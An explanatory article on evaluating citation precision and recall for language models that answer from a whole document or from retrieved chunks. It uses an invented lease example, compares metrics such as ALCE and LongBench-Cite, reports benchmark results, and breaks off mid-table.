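# Citation precision when models answer from a whole document or from retrieved chunks

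## What it means for a model to cite a document, and two ways to give it the text

A language model can answer questions about a document that a person supplies, such as a contract, a research paper or a government report. Its answers can be fluent even when the document doesn't support them, and researchers call the unsupported parts hallucinations. Citations are the usual way to help people catch these. The model links a claim in its answer to the passage that should support it, so a person can check that passage instead of rereading the whole document.

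A developer can give the model the text in two ways. In the whole-document setup, the model has the full source in its context when it answers and cites. In the retrieved-chunk setup, the developer splits the source into chunks beforehand, a search step picks some of them for each question, and the model receives only those. The choice can change both the answer and the citations, and a setup that improves one may harm the other.

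This field is young, and researchers use its terms loosely. In *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) narrowed 805 papers to 134 on generating text with evidence. They found that the aim was citation in 75% of them, attribution in 62% and quotation in 13%, with a good deal of overlap. Most of the approaches draw on text from outside the model. Of those, 58% retrieve text before the model writes, 18% look for evidence after the answer is written, and 4% search while the model is writing. The other 20% put the evidence straight into the prompt without retrieval, which is the closest category to the whole-document setup. The retrieved-chunk setup had therefore been studied much more, at least up to February 2025, when they ran their search.

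### Statements, source units and an invented lease

A statement is one claim in the model's answer, usually a sentence. A source unit is a numbered piece of the source text. A citation links a statement to a source unit, and a statement can have several citations or none. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, split answers into statements at sentence boundaries and allow at most three citations per statement. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *LongCite*, have the model mark where each statement begins and ends, based on meaning.

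Source units vary much more in size. Gao and colleagues use 100-word passages. Zhang and colleagues mainly use sentences, and let one citation cover several consecutive ones. Of the papers surveyed by Schreieder and colleagues, 43% use whole documents, 40% use paragraphs and 12% use sentences.

Anthropic's *Citations*, a guide to the citation feature of its Claude models, describes a commercial version. The software splits plain text into sentences, and the model cites one sentence or several in a row. Each citation includes the quoted words and the character positions where they start and end. For a PDF, the citation gives a range of pages instead of character positions. Developers who want other units can supply their own blocks of text, which the software leaves as they are.

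An invented lease of 40 numbered sentences illustrates the definitions. Sentence 12 reads, "The tenant may end this lease by giving three months' written notice." Sentence 31 reads, "The right to end this lease by notice does not apply during the first year." The other sentences cover matters such as rent, repairs and keys. Somebody asks whether a tenant can leave after eight months. The right answer is no, and a full explanation needs both sentence 12, which creates the right to leave, and sentence 31, which withholds it for the first year.

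### When a passage supports a statement

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines support in a way that later work on citations has adopted. A statement *s* is attributable to the passages *P* that a system offers if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, the sentence "According to *P*, *s*".

The main example is a passage about the musician George Harrison that gives his date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the release date of his first solo album, November 1968. The statement that Harrison was 25 when the album came out passes the test because the hearer can work out his age from the two dates, even though the passage doesn't state it. The sentence "He was 25 years old" does not pass on its own, because the hearer can't tell who "he" is or which year it concerns. If an earlier turn of the conversation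 settles both points, the hearer judges the sentence with those details filled in.

The human annotators in the study therefore worked in two steps. First, with the source hidden, they judged whether they understood the statement, because people who can see the source tend to use it to make sense of an unclear sentence. Then they saw the source and judged whether it supported all of the information in the statement. Under the instructions, they had to mark a statement "not fully attributable" if it was worded misleadingly, left out important context or changed a detail even slightly.

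It is harder to decide how much outside knowledge a hearer may use. Suppose a passage gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the statement gives the length of the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy as 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the hearer also has to know that these three films make up the trilogy. Rashkin and colleagues list this as a difficult case and accept that real annotators' judgments will vary with their background.

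The verdict also depends on what *P* contains. A hearer who has only sentence 12 of the lease will affirm the statement "A tenant can leave after eight months by giving three months' notice", but one who also has sentence 31 will reject it. A system that offers too little of the source can therefore pass the test with a statement that the full source contradicts.

The test also doesn't establish whether an answer is true. If the lease misstates the tenant's legal rights, an answer that repeats the mistake is still attributable to the lease. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave the quality of the source to other measures.

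### From document to prompt

A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, often a word or part of a word. Anthropic says a token is about 3.5 English characters for its own models. The context window is all the text a model can refer to while it generates an answer, including the answer itself. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to a "working memory" and adds that accuracy and recall fall as the number of tokens grows, so a larger window doesn't guarantee a better answer.

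Before anyone asks a question, the developer splits the source into chunks, for example of 100 words each. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. Top-*k* retrieval scores every chunk against the question, by comparing embeddings or matching words, and passes the *k* highest-scoring chunks to the model.

Window size used to determine which setup to use. The model that Gao and colleagues used for most of their experiments in 2023 had a window of about 4,000 tokens, which could safely hold five of their passages. The models that Zhang and colleagues trained a year later take up to 128,000 tokens, and Anthropic listed a window of a million, then in beta, for Claude Opus 4.6. A lease or a research paper now fits easily, so retrieval has become optional for a single document, but it is still necessary for a collection like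 the 21 million Wikipedia passages in the test by Gao and colleagues.

The word "chunk" can be misleading. In Anthropic's guide to citations, "chunking" a document into sentences only numbers the places a citation can point to, and the model still receives the full text. Zhang and colleagues likewise describe citations to fixed chunks of 128 tokens with the whole document in context. How much text a citation covers and how much text the model receives are separate decisions, and if a comparison changes both at once, we can't tell which one made the difference.

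### Five arrangements

Earlier tests of citation mostly used sources too large for any context window, so a bad citation could come from either the search or the model. *Attribute or Abstain* (Buchmann, Liu and Gurevych, 2024) used single documents, for which a developer can leave out the search. The documents came from six datasets, with average lengths between about 1,300 and 8,500 words. The paper compared five arrangements, and its source units, called segments, are paragraphs in most of the datasets and sentences in one.

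| Arrangement | Text the model has when it answers | What chooses the cited text | Setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct citation | The full document | The model, in the same step as the answer | Whole-document |
| Post-hoc citation | The full document | A search, after the answer exists | Mixed |
| Retrieve, then read | Two retrieved segments (five in one dataset) | The search: whatever it retrieved counts as the evidence | Retrieved-chunk |
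| Reduced direct citation | Ten retrieved segments | The model, in the same step as the answer | Retrieved-chunk |
| Reduced post-hoc citation | Ten retrieved segments | A second search, after the answer exists | Retrieved-chunk |

In post-hoc citation on the full document, the model answers from the whole text, as in the whole-document setup, but a search picks the passages to cite. Citation quality therefore depends on the search and not on the model's ability to cite. The term "post-hoc citation" also covers systems in which the model had no document. In one variant Gao and colleagues tried, the model answers from memory and a search then attaches the best-matching passage to each statement.

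In the lease example, direct citation gives the model the question and all 40 numbered sentences, including the two that matter. The model may still overlook one of them, but it has what it needs to write "No: a tenant can leave on three months' notice, but not in the first year" and to cite sentences 12 and 31.

With post-hoc citation, the model has the same 40 sentences and writes the same answer, but without pointers. A search then looks for matching passages. Buchmann and colleagues build the search query from both the question and the finished answer, which helps in the lease example because notice and the first year are mentioned only in the answer.

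For the other arrangements, suppose the developer has cut the lease into five chunks of eight sentences. Sentence 12 is in the chunk that runs from sentence 9 to 16, and sentence 31 is in the chunk from 25 to 32. If the system retrieves two chunks before the model reads anything, the search is based only on the question. It may well return sentences 9 to 16, which deal with ending the lease, and sentences 33 to 40, which explain how a departing tenant hands back the keys. The model's input then lacks the first-year rule, and the model will probably answer "Yes, on three months' notice". If the search does better and returns both of the right chunks, the answer is correct, but only two of the 16 sentences given as evidence matter.

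The reduced arrangements lessen this problem by keeping a larger share of the document, say three chunks of the five, so sentence 31 is more likely to be included. In reduced direct citation, the model chooses what to cite from the chunks it received. The basic method of Gao and colleagues has the same form. The prompt lists the top passages by number, and the model cites them by number after each sentence it writes.

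Zhang and colleagues object that retrieval can harm the answer because the model works from incomplete information, that post-hoc citation adds steps that keep the user waiting, and that coarse chunks leave the user to find the supporting words. But a model that has to answer and cite at once is doing two jobs, and Buchmann and colleagues point to earlier work in which splitting a task improved performance. A shorter input might also help, though cutting up a coherent document can destroy the connections between its parts, as it does in the lease. Deciding between these arguments requires testing the arrangements on the same questions.

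### Right, supported, and quick to confirm

Calling a cited answer "good" can mean that it is right, that the cited text supports it, or that a reader can confirm this quickly. The lease shows how an answer can meet some of these criteria but not others.

| Answer to "Can a tenant leave after eight months?" | Cited text | Right? | Supported by the cited text? | Reading needed to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
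| No: three months' notice, but not in the first year | Sentences 12 and 31 | Yes | Yes | Two sentences |
| The same | Sentence 12 | Yes | No | One sentence, then a hunt for the rest |
| The same | Sentences 1 to 40 | Yes | Yes | The whole lease |
| Yes, on three months' notice | Sentences 9 to 16 | No | Yes | Eight sentences |

Correct answers with insufficient citations are common in at least some settings. Buchmann and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, answer questions about research papers and cite directly from the full text, then examined by hand the 50 answers with the lowest support scores. In 46 of them the cited evidence was insufficient, although the answers were often correct. Because these were the worst cases, the count doesn't measure how often this happens overall. In these cases, the model had often found the answer but failed to cite everything it was based on, especially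 when the answer combined several facts.

A system can also cite well but answer poorly. Gao and colleagues produced this result deliberately by having a system return the first two sentences of the top retrieved passage as its answer and cite that passage. The citations scored almost perfectly, since a passage supports its own sentences, but the answers covered too little of what the questions asked. Gao and colleagues therefore score correctness and citation quality separately, as do Zhang and colleagues.

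A citation can fully support a statement and still be nearly useless if it is slow to check. A model that cited the entire document for every statement would seldom lack support for a true one. Zhang and colleagues therefore also measure the length of the cited text, reasoning that users can validate shorter citations more easily. Gao and colleagues give the same reason for using 100-word passages, whereas some commercial systems cite entire web pages. This is plausible, but it is an assumption about readers, and factors other than length could matter to them. Schreieder and colleagues note that quotations and coloured highlights lead a user directly to the supporting words, which a citation number alone does not.

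The last row of the table is the most troublesome for a reader. Someone who reads sentences 9 to 16 will find the right to leave on three months' notice, as the answer claims, and will have no reason to read on to sentence 31.

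## How to score citations

A citation score has to cover both citation recall, which measures whether the cited text supports the whole statement, and citation precision, which measures whether all of the cited text is relevant to it. Researchers agree on this but score partial support differently, so the same citation can score 0 under one set of rules and 0.67 under another.

### ALCE: a statement is supported or it isn't

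ALCE is the test that Gao and colleagues built for models that cite retrieved passages. It relies on a judge model called TRUE, which takes two texts and outputs 1 if the second follows from the first and 0 if it doesn't. Write φ(*text*, *s*) for that output, where *s* is a statement and *C* is the set of passages it cites. The rules are:

- The recall of *s* is 1 if *s* has at least one citation and φ(all of *C* joined together, *s*) = 1. Otherwise it is 0.
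- A citation *c* is irrelevant if φ(*c*, *s*) = 0 and φ(*C* without *c*, *s*) = 1. In words, *c* doesn't support the statement alone, and the other citations still do without it.
- The precision of *c* is 1 if the recall of *s* is 1 and *c* is not irrelevant. Otherwise it is 0.

ALCE then averages recall over the statements in an answer and precision over its citations.

Precision depends on recall because nearly every citation under an unsupported statement would otherwise pass the removal test. If the citations together don't support the statement, removing one will hardly ever make the rest support it. The rules also allow redundant citations, so if two passages each fully support the statement, both count as precise. Gao and colleagues chose this because writers often cite redundant sources to add credibility, and readers may welcome a second source for something like medical advice.

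Suppose the model writes, "A tenant can end the lease on three months' notice, but not in the first year," and cites sentence 12 of the lease (the right), sentence 31 (the exception) and sentence 5, which is about rent. Together the three sentences support the statement, so recall is 1. Sentence 12 doesn't support the statement alone, but the other two don't support it without sentence 12, so sentence 12 is relevant. Sentence 31 is relevant for the same reason. Sentence 5 is irrelevant because it doesn't support the statement alone and the other two support it without sentence 5. Two of the three citations are relevant, so precision is 2/3.

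The removal test goes wrong when two citations support the same part of a statement. Suppose sentence 14 of the lease repeated the notice rule, and the model cited 12, 14 and 31. Neither 12 nor 14 supports the whole statement alone, and removing either one leaves the statement fully supported by the other two citations. ALCE would count both as irrelevant and give a precision of 1/3, although a reader would find nothing wrong with either. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this fault but couldn't fix it in 2023, because no model they had could reliably recognise partial support, and asking ChatGPT to do so gave poor results.

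The rules have lasted all the same. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) adapts them to answers that cite multimodal documents. Gao and colleagues report recall and precision separately, while *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) combines them into citation F1, the harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two. With a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.55 but F1 is only 0.18, so a system can't score well by including the right citations among many useless ones. The lease citation with the stray sentence 5 gets an F1 of 2 × 2/3 × 1 / (2/3 + 1) = 0.8.

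### LongBench-Cite: partial credit, and a measure of length

LongBench-Cite, Zhang and colleagues' test for whole documents, keeps the two scores but replaces TRUE with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which can make finer distinctions. Recall is 1 if the cited text fully supports the statement, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. A citation is precise if it supports at least one key point of the statement, whatever the other citations contain. This avoids the problem with sentence 14.

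The rules also differ for statements without citations. Suppose an answer opens with "There are two points to consider" and then gives the lease statement with citations to 12 and 31. Under ALCE, the opening has a recall of 0, so the answer's recall is 0.5. Under LongBench-Cite, GPT-4o first checks whether an uncited statement is an introduction, a transition, a summary or reasoning based on earlier parts of the answer. If it is, its recall is 1, so this answer's recall is also 1. A model that adds such statements can therefore score lower under ALCE than under LongBench-Cite with the same citations.

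The table gives scores for several ways of citing the lease statement. The last two rows apply only if one citation can cover several consecutive sentences.

| Text cited | ALCE: recall, precision, F1 | LongBench-Cite: recall, precision, F1 | Sentences to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 31 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 2 |
| 12, 31 and 5 | 1, 2/3, 0.8 | 1, 2/3, 0.8 | 3 |
| 12, 31 and 14 (if 14 repeated the notice rule) | 1, 1/3, 0.5 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |
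| 12 only | 0, 0, 0 | 0.5, 1, 0.67 | 1 |
| Two chunks: 11–20 and 31–40 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 20 |
| One span: 1–40 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 40 |

The two metrics disagree most in the row where only sentence 12 is cited. That sentence supports half of the statement, so a reader who checks the citation can at least confirm the notice period. LongBench-Cite gives credit for this, while ALCE scores the citation the same as one to the rent clause. Which is better depends on how the answer will be used. LongBench-Cite's 0.67 seems generous if somebody will act on the unsupported half, as a tenant eight months into the lease might.

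The last two rows have the same perfect F1 as the first, which is why Zhang and colleagues report citation length, the average number of tokens in a cited snippet, alongside F1. Citing the 40 sentences individually would lower precision to 0.05, since only two of them are relevant. Larger units tend to raise precision because a larger block is more likely to contain something relevant.

Citation length is an average per snippet, though, so it doesn't show how much a reader has to check in total. Suppose each sentence of the lease has 20 tokens. A model that cites ten scattered sentences has a citation length of 20, while a model that cites one run of three sentences has a length of 60, even though its reader has only 60 tokens to read instead of 200. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measure the total with citation volume, which is the number of cited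 chunks multiplied by the number of sentences in each. The two ten-sentence chunks therefore have a volume of 20 sentences. Anyone who cares about checking time should report both the total and the average.

The way F1 is calculated can confuse people who compare published tables. Zhang and colleagues compute F1 for each answer and average the results, whereas Wang and colleagues compute it for each statement. An average of F1 scores can differ from the F1 calculated from average precision and recall. On one part of LongBench-Cite, GPT-4o had an average recall of 46.7 and an average precision of 53.5, which would give an F1 of 49.9, but its reported F1 is 46.7.

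### Scoring against gold evidence

All the scores above compare a statement with the text the model cited for it. The alternative is to compare the cited text with gold evidence, the passages that somebody marked in advance as supporting the right answer. This needs no judge model, since a program only has to match sentence numbers. Buchmann and colleagues call this score evidence F1 and use it on three of their six datasets, the ones where the model picks its answer from a fixed list.

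For the lease, the gold evidence is sentences 12 and 31. Citing 12, 31 and 5 gives an evidence precision of 2/3, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.8, the same as before. The two methods give different scores when the answer is wrong. The earlier wrong answer, "Yes, on three months' notice", which cites sentences 9 to 16, gets an F1 of 1 from both ALCE and LongBench-Cite. Against the gold evidence, it gets a precision of 1/8, a recall of 1/2 and an F1 of 0.2, because the cited chunk has seven other sentences and only one of the two gold ones, and is missing the first-year rule.

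Scoring against gold evidence has the opposite weakness, because it penalizes a model for citing good evidence that the annotators didn't list. If sentence 14 repeated the notice rule, an answer that cited 14 and 31 would have full support but an evidence F1 of 0.5. Buchmann and colleagues consider evidence F1 too rigid for free-form answers because a model may word its answer differently from the expected one and still support it well. For datasets with free-form answers, they use the share of statements that the cited text supports, which is the same as citation recall.

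In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) use a joint score that counts a question as passed only if the answer is right and the model has cited every gold line. One of their test questions asks which smart wearable came from a company based in Mumbai. Line 56 of the text says that Himalaya Inc. launched a wearable called FitBand, and line 67 says that the company is based in Mumbai. A model that answers "FitBand" and cites only line 56 fails the joint test even though its answer is right.

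This test gives no credit for citing only one of two gold lines, but it doesn't penalize extra lines, so a model that cited every line in the text would pass the evidence half each time. A joint score therefore needs a measure of length or precision beside it, as F1 does. Banerjee and colleagues also note that their score assumes the gold evidence is complete and unambiguous, while real questions may have several valid sets of evidence.

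A developer who has gold evidence should use both methods. Support scores show whether readers can confirm the answer's claims, and gold evidence shows whether the answer is based on all the text it should be.

### How far to trust a judge model

Support scores are only as accurate as the judge that assigns them. Researchers test judges by having people label a sample of the same statements and citations. The results below come from four studies.

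| Judge model | What people labelled | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| TRUE, in Gao and colleagues | Answers from two ALCE datasets | 85.1% on recall, 77.6% on precision |
| TRUE with ALCE's rules, in Zhang and colleagues | 150 answers about long texts | 64.7% on recall, 47.4% on precision |
| GPT-4o, in Zhang and colleagues | The same 150 answers | 75.0% on recall, 88.8% on precision |
| Minicheck or TRUE, whichever did best, in Buchmann and colleagues | 200 answers or sentences from each of three datasets | 79% to 83% on support |
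| Qwen3-Next-80B, in Wang and colleagues | 200 statements | 81.0% exact agreement on F1 |

A well-chosen judge disagrees with people on roughly one case in five, but people also disagree with each other. The two annotators in the study by Buchmann and colleagues reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.74 to 0.77, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

TRUE did much worse on the long texts than on ALCE's own data. This is partly because people labelled the long-text answers under the LongBench-Cite rules, which count a citation as precise if it gives partial support, while ALCE's rules have no category for partial support. The texts may have contributed too, since some are in Chinese and TRUE was trained on English examples. The choice of judge changed the results, so an F1 score means little unless the judge is named. For the smaller of the two models that Zhang and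 colleagues trained, F1 was 82.6 with people's labels, 67.4 with GPT-4o's and 42.0 with ALCE's. The scores from people and from GPT-4o both put that model above the larger one, while ALCE's scores put it below.

A judge's errors are worse when they lean in one direction than when they are random. In ALCE's validation, human annotators accepted about a third of the citations it had flagged as irrelevant, mostly because of partial support. GPT-4o also judges citations more harshly than people do, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to cited snippets with unclear pronouns such as "he" or "our method". If sentence 31 of the lease read "This right does not apply during the first year", a judge given only that sentence couldn't tell which right it meant. This probably lowers scores for single-sentence citations more than for longer ones, since a longer snippet is more likely to include the noun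 being referred to.

Even unbiased errors make systems look more alike than they are. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time on both supported and unsupported statements. A system with 90% of its statements truly supported would then score 74%, and a system with 70% would score 62%, so a real difference of 20 points would appear as 12.

Raw agreement can also make a judge look better than it is when most statements are supported, because a judge that labels nearly every statement as supported will usually be right. Buchmann and colleagues therefore also report balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on supported and unsupported cases. A judge called AttrScore had an accuracy of 76% on government reports but a balanced accuracy of 52%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. The judges they chose instead had balanced accuracies between 78% and 83%.

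Wang and colleagues went furthest in checking whether their judge favours citations of a particular size, which matters because their study compares chunk sizes. They labelled 200 statements themselves, without knowing the chunk size or the model. Exact agreement with the judge on F1 was 82.9% for chunks of one or two sentences and 80.3% for chunks of 16 or 32, and they conclude that the judge is stable. Cohen's kappa is less reassuring. It fell from 0.78 to 0.64 between the same two groups, although with only 200 statements this could be chance. They also rescored 35,926 statements with a second judge model, and the two sets of F1 scores had a correlation of 0.88, with almost no average difference. This rules out a quirk of one judge, but both models could still make the same mistakes.

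### What support leaves out

*CiteEval* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) argues that support is the wrong thing to measure, or at least not enough. Suppose a model explains Newton's first law and cites a science-fiction film script that states it correctly. The script supports the statement, so recall is perfect even if the search also returned a physics textbook, because the judge never compares the citation with other text the model could have cited. ALCE also gives 0 to a citation that supports only part of a statement, the same score as for no citation, even when nothing better exists and the citation would help a reader.

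Xu and colleagues also argue that some statements shouldn't be in the score. Annotators labelled the origin of each statement in a set of model answers and found that 87.0% drew on the retrieved passages, 9.3% on earlier parts of the answer, 3.1% on the model's own knowledge and 0.6% on the user's question. About one statement in eight therefore had nothing in the passages to cite. ALCE penalises these statements and LongBench-Cite gives many of them a recall of 1, while Xu and colleagues leave them out.

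For the remaining statements, annotators edited the citations and then rated them from 1 to 5. They left 67.8% of the citations unchanged. They most often added missing evidence (11.3%), which a recall score should also detect. But 6.7% of the edits added a more credible source and 4.5% removed a redundant one, and a test of whether citations support a statement isn't designed to detect either problem. Credibility matters less when there is only one document, since every sentence has the same author, but redundancy still matters because each extra citation gives the reader more to read.

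Xu and colleagues then built an automatic version, CiteEval-Auto, which gives the judge all the retrieved passages, the question and the full answer. For single statements, its ratings correlated at 0.73 with the human ones, compared with 0.61 for recall under the LongBench-Cite rules and 0.41 for recall under rules like ALCE's. For whole answers, the correlation for LongBench-Cite recall was 0.53, but the correlation for its precision was about zero, which lowered the correlation for its F1 to 0.12. People's overall impression of an answer's citations apparently had little to do with the share that were relevant.

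The comparison favours CiteEval-Auto, because the annotators followed guidelines based on the same principles as the metric. People asked only whether the text supports the statement might have agreed more with the older scores. Each answer also came from ten retrieved passages, so the result may not apply to whole documents. The criticism still applies to them, but a judge can only detect that the model missed relevant text if the judge has that text. With the whole lease, it could detect that sentence 31 bears on the answer and that the model didn't use it, but with only the retrieved chunks it couldn't if the search had missed sentence 31 too.

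### Conditions for a fair comparison

A developer comparing the whole-document and retrieved-chunk setups has to keep everything else the same, including several things that are easy to overlook.

For a fair comparison, both setups need the same candidate text. In one experiment by Banerjee and colleagues, the whole-document model received every article with gold evidence plus 20 others, while the search had to find its chunks among 609 articles. They say this measures how much searching a large collection hurts results and isn't a like-for-like comparison. In another experiment, both setups drew on the same 11 research papers, which is the fairer design for somebody with a fixed set of documents.

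The gold evidence must also be the same whether the model receives the whole document or retrieved chunks. Banerjee and colleagues convert gold facts into line numbers in whatever text the model received, so a fact that the search didn't return has no gold line. For the lease, suppose the search returns sentences 9 to 16 and 33 to 40. The gold list shrinks to sentence 12, so a model that cites only sentence 12 passes the evidence test, but a model given the whole lease would fail with the same citation. Something like this seems to have happened in their results. With four chunks per question, the search returned all the gold facts for 14% of the 50 questions, yet GPT-5 passed the strict evidence test on 38%. A fair score would fix the gold list before the search and count any gold fact the search didn't return as a miss.

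The systems being compared should also cite the same source unit, or at least similar amounts of text. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models scored lower than larger ones on government reports partly because the larger models cited longer snippets. One larger model's snippets averaged 188 tokens, compared with 86 for one of their own models. Wang and colleagues deal with this by grouping statements by the number of sentences cited, such as 8 to 15, and comparing chunk sizes only within each group.

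The same judge should score both setups, under the same rules for uncited statements, and neither system should have used that judge to pick its answers. Gao and colleagues generated four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic citation recall. On one dataset, this raised recall by 8.6 points when ALCE scored it but by only 4.6 when people did, so roughly half of the apparent gain came from the judge scoring the chosen answers higher than people did.

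Refusals need a separate rule because a model may reply that it found no answer, which leaves no citations to score. Buchmann and colleagues leave refusals out of the support score, but note that this could reward a model for refusing too often. For example, if a system refuses five of ten questions and supports four of its five answers, its support score is 80%, although only four of the ten questions got a supported answer. They therefore add a separate score for whether the model refuses the right questions.

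Counting refusals as answers can also inflate the scores of models whose searches fail. In the test with 11 research papers, 12 of the 50 questions had no answer in the text, so the correct reply was "Unanswerable". The models with retrieved chunks refused 24% to 40% of the questions that did have an answer, compared with 13% to 18% for the whole-document models. A model that refuses because the search failed will also refuse the unanswerable questions and get full marks for them by accident. The two setups looked tied across all 50 questions, but a difference appeared when Banerjee and colleagues scored the 38 answerable ones separately.

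## Citing from a whole document in context

When the full document is in context, the developer has to label the text so that the model can cite parts of it, then convert the cited labels back into text that a reader can check. The developer doesn't need to set up a search step.

### Numbering, prompting and parsing

Zhang and colleagues published the full prompt that they used for LongBench-Cite, which makes a good template. The software first splits the document into sentences and puts a number in front of each. But one of their sample citations begins "(NYSE: AMG) is a strategic partner to independent investment management firms", apparently because the software treated a full stop in the company's name as the end of a sentence. A reader who follows that citation never sees the name. Contracts and research papers are full of abbreviations and numbered clauses, so a developer should read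 some of the split text before going further.

The prompt contains instructions, one worked example, the numbered document and the question. The model has to put each statement between a pair of tags and end it with the numbers of the sentences it used, written as ranges. Statements that need no citation, such as introductions and summaries, still get an empty pair of citation tags, so the software can distinguish a deliberate omission from a formatting error. The prompt repeats the instructions after the document, presumably because the first copy may be tens of thousands of tokens back. For the lease, the model should answer with one statement citing the ranges 12–12 and 31–31.

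The software then reads the numbers, discards any that don't exist in the document and looks up the sentences. The quoted words come from the document, so the model can't misquote them. In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) ask the model to copy out each cited sentence below its answer, but their software still rebuilds the list from the numbers.

Banerjee and colleagues use a simpler format for short answers. The model returns a record with two fields, the line numbers and then the answer, or "NA" if the text doesn't contain one. This works for an answer of a few words, but in a longer answer, a single list of lines wouldn't show which line supports which statement.

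### Citing while writing or afterwards

The model can also answer first and add citations in a second step, with the whole document in context both times. The model picks the supporting passages itself, whereas in the post-hoc citation described earlier, a search picks them.

Zhang and colleagues had GLM-4, a model from Zhipu AI, either cite sentences while writing or add citations afterwards. When it cited while writing, its citation F1 was 65.4, but its correctness score was only 95% of its score without citations. When it added citations afterwards, correctness stayed the same because the wording of the answers didn't change, but F1 was only 57.3. Both differences were largest on LongBench-Chat, the part of the test with the longest texts. There, citing while writing raised F1 from 34.3 to 47.1 and lowered correctness from 79.8 to 69.4. Citing while writing may produce better citations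 because the model can fit each statement to the sentences it is about to cite, whereas a finished statement may mix details from all over the document.

Saxena and colleagues made a broader comparison and reached the opposite conclusion, recommending that high-stakes applications add citations after generating the answer. They tested four methods of each kind on four datasets: ALCE, LongBench-Cite, a set of scientific sentences that need a reference, and FEVER, a set of factual claims to verify. All but one of the methods ran on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. Their F1 scores measure agreement with gold citations, so they aren't comparable with the support scores that Zhang and colleagues report, even for the same questions.

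The paper's results for long documents are less clear than its recommendation. On LongBench-Cite, the simplest methods, which use no retrieval, had an F1 of 0.10 when the model cited while writing and 0.04 when it cited afterwards. With retrieval, the scores were 0.17 and 0.09. The most elaborate methods scored about 0.12 either way. Among the methods with retrieval, citing afterwards had higher coverage, which the paper defines as the share of gold citations that appear in the response (78% against 58%). But the paper defines recall in nearly the same way, and citing afterwards had lower recall (9% against 17%), so it is hard to know what the coverage score adds.

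The human ratings favour adding citations afterwards. Two annotators judged that the evidence backed every claim in 78% of the answers with citations added afterwards, compared with 69% of the others. They found invented or out-of-collection citations in 37% of the first group and 41% of the second. However, these figures average over all methods and datasets, including short texts and methods with retrieval. One automatic result is also suspicious. On ALCE, the simplest method of citing afterwards had a precision of 1.00 and an F1 of 0.88, while the version with retrieval scored only 0.34. Saxena and colleagues don't explain this result, which contradicts their conclusion that retrieval matters most.

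For a long document in context, the GLM-4 comparison is more useful because it used the same model and text throughout and varied only whether the model cited while writing or afterwards. It suggests citing while writing if the citations matter most, and citing afterwards if the answer mustn't suffer. However, it tested only one model, from 2024, and some newer models don't seem to face the same trade-off.

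### What two benchmarks found in 2024

LongBench-Cite has 1,000 questions in English and Chinese. Zhang and colleagues used it to test seven models that had not been specially trained to cite sentences. The correctness scores below are out of 100, first for answers without citations and then for answers with them.

| Model | Citation F1 | Citation length (tokens) | Correctness without citations | Correctness with citations |
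|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 67.2 | 132 | 78.3 | 77.6 |
| GPT-4o | 65.6 | 220 | 78.2 | 69.4 |
| GLM-4 | 65.4 | 169 | 77.2 | 73.7 |
| Mistral Large | 51.5 | 132 | 76.4 | 73.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 40.4 | 174 | 65.5 | 62.0 |
| GLM-4-9B | 27.2 | 96 | 70.8 | 62.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 100 | 60.2 | 52.1 |

The top three models had similar citation F1 scores, but GPT-4o's snippets averaged about six sentences, so its readers had much more to check. Models that answered equally well didn't always cite equally well. Mistral Large was as correct as GLM-4 when both had to cite, but its citation F1 was 14 points lower. Zhang and colleagues found that the open models often broke the required format, left statements uncited, and cited text that supported a statement only partly or not at all.

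Asking for citations lowered the average correctness of all seven models, though Claude 3 Sonnet lost less than a point. GPT-4o lost the most on summarizing government reports, where its score fell from 61.3 to 46.0. Zhang and colleagues attribute the losses to a mismatch between answers with citations and the models' earlier training data. That would fit their later finding that models trained on cited answers became more correct.

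*L-CiteEval* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) covers a wider range of work. Its 11 tasks include questions on one or several documents, summaries, long conversations and artificial search puzzles. The texts run from 8,000 to 48,000 tokens, and citations point to chunks of 128 or 256 tokens. The scoring follows ALCE's rules but uses a judge model built for longer passages.

Of the 11 models tested, the three closed ones (whose makers don't publish the weights) generally cited better than the eight open ones. On questions that draw on several documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a citation F1 of 58.6 and GPT-4o 56.1, while the best open model, Llama-3.1-70B, had 50.7. The gap was wider when the model had to find one planted fact in a long text, where GPT-4o scored 76.4 and GLM-4-9B, the best open model on that task, scored 47.8. But OpenAI's o1-mini, a closed model built for reasoning, scored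 only 26.3 on the planted fact, and GLM-4-9B nearly matched GPT-4o on conversations.

The models' answers differed much less than their citations. On questions about a single document, answers from Qwen2-57B, an open model, contained 62% of the expected words or facts, against 70% for GPT-4o. Qwen2-57B's citation F1 was 3.8, against 33.5 for GPT-4o. Tang and colleagues conclude that open models tend to answer from what they learned in training and not from the text. That is possible, but a model that used the right chunk and cited the wrong number would get the same score.

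Their test of length alone is more informative. It used the same questions with different amounts of irrelevant text added. The answer scores in the table measure recall for the questions and word overlap with a reference summary for the summaries.

| Task | Model | Citation F1 up to 8K tokens | 8K–16K | 16K–32K | Answer score, shortest and longest texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about stories | GPT-4o | 62.1 | 46.7 | 33.3 | 62.6, 64.8 |
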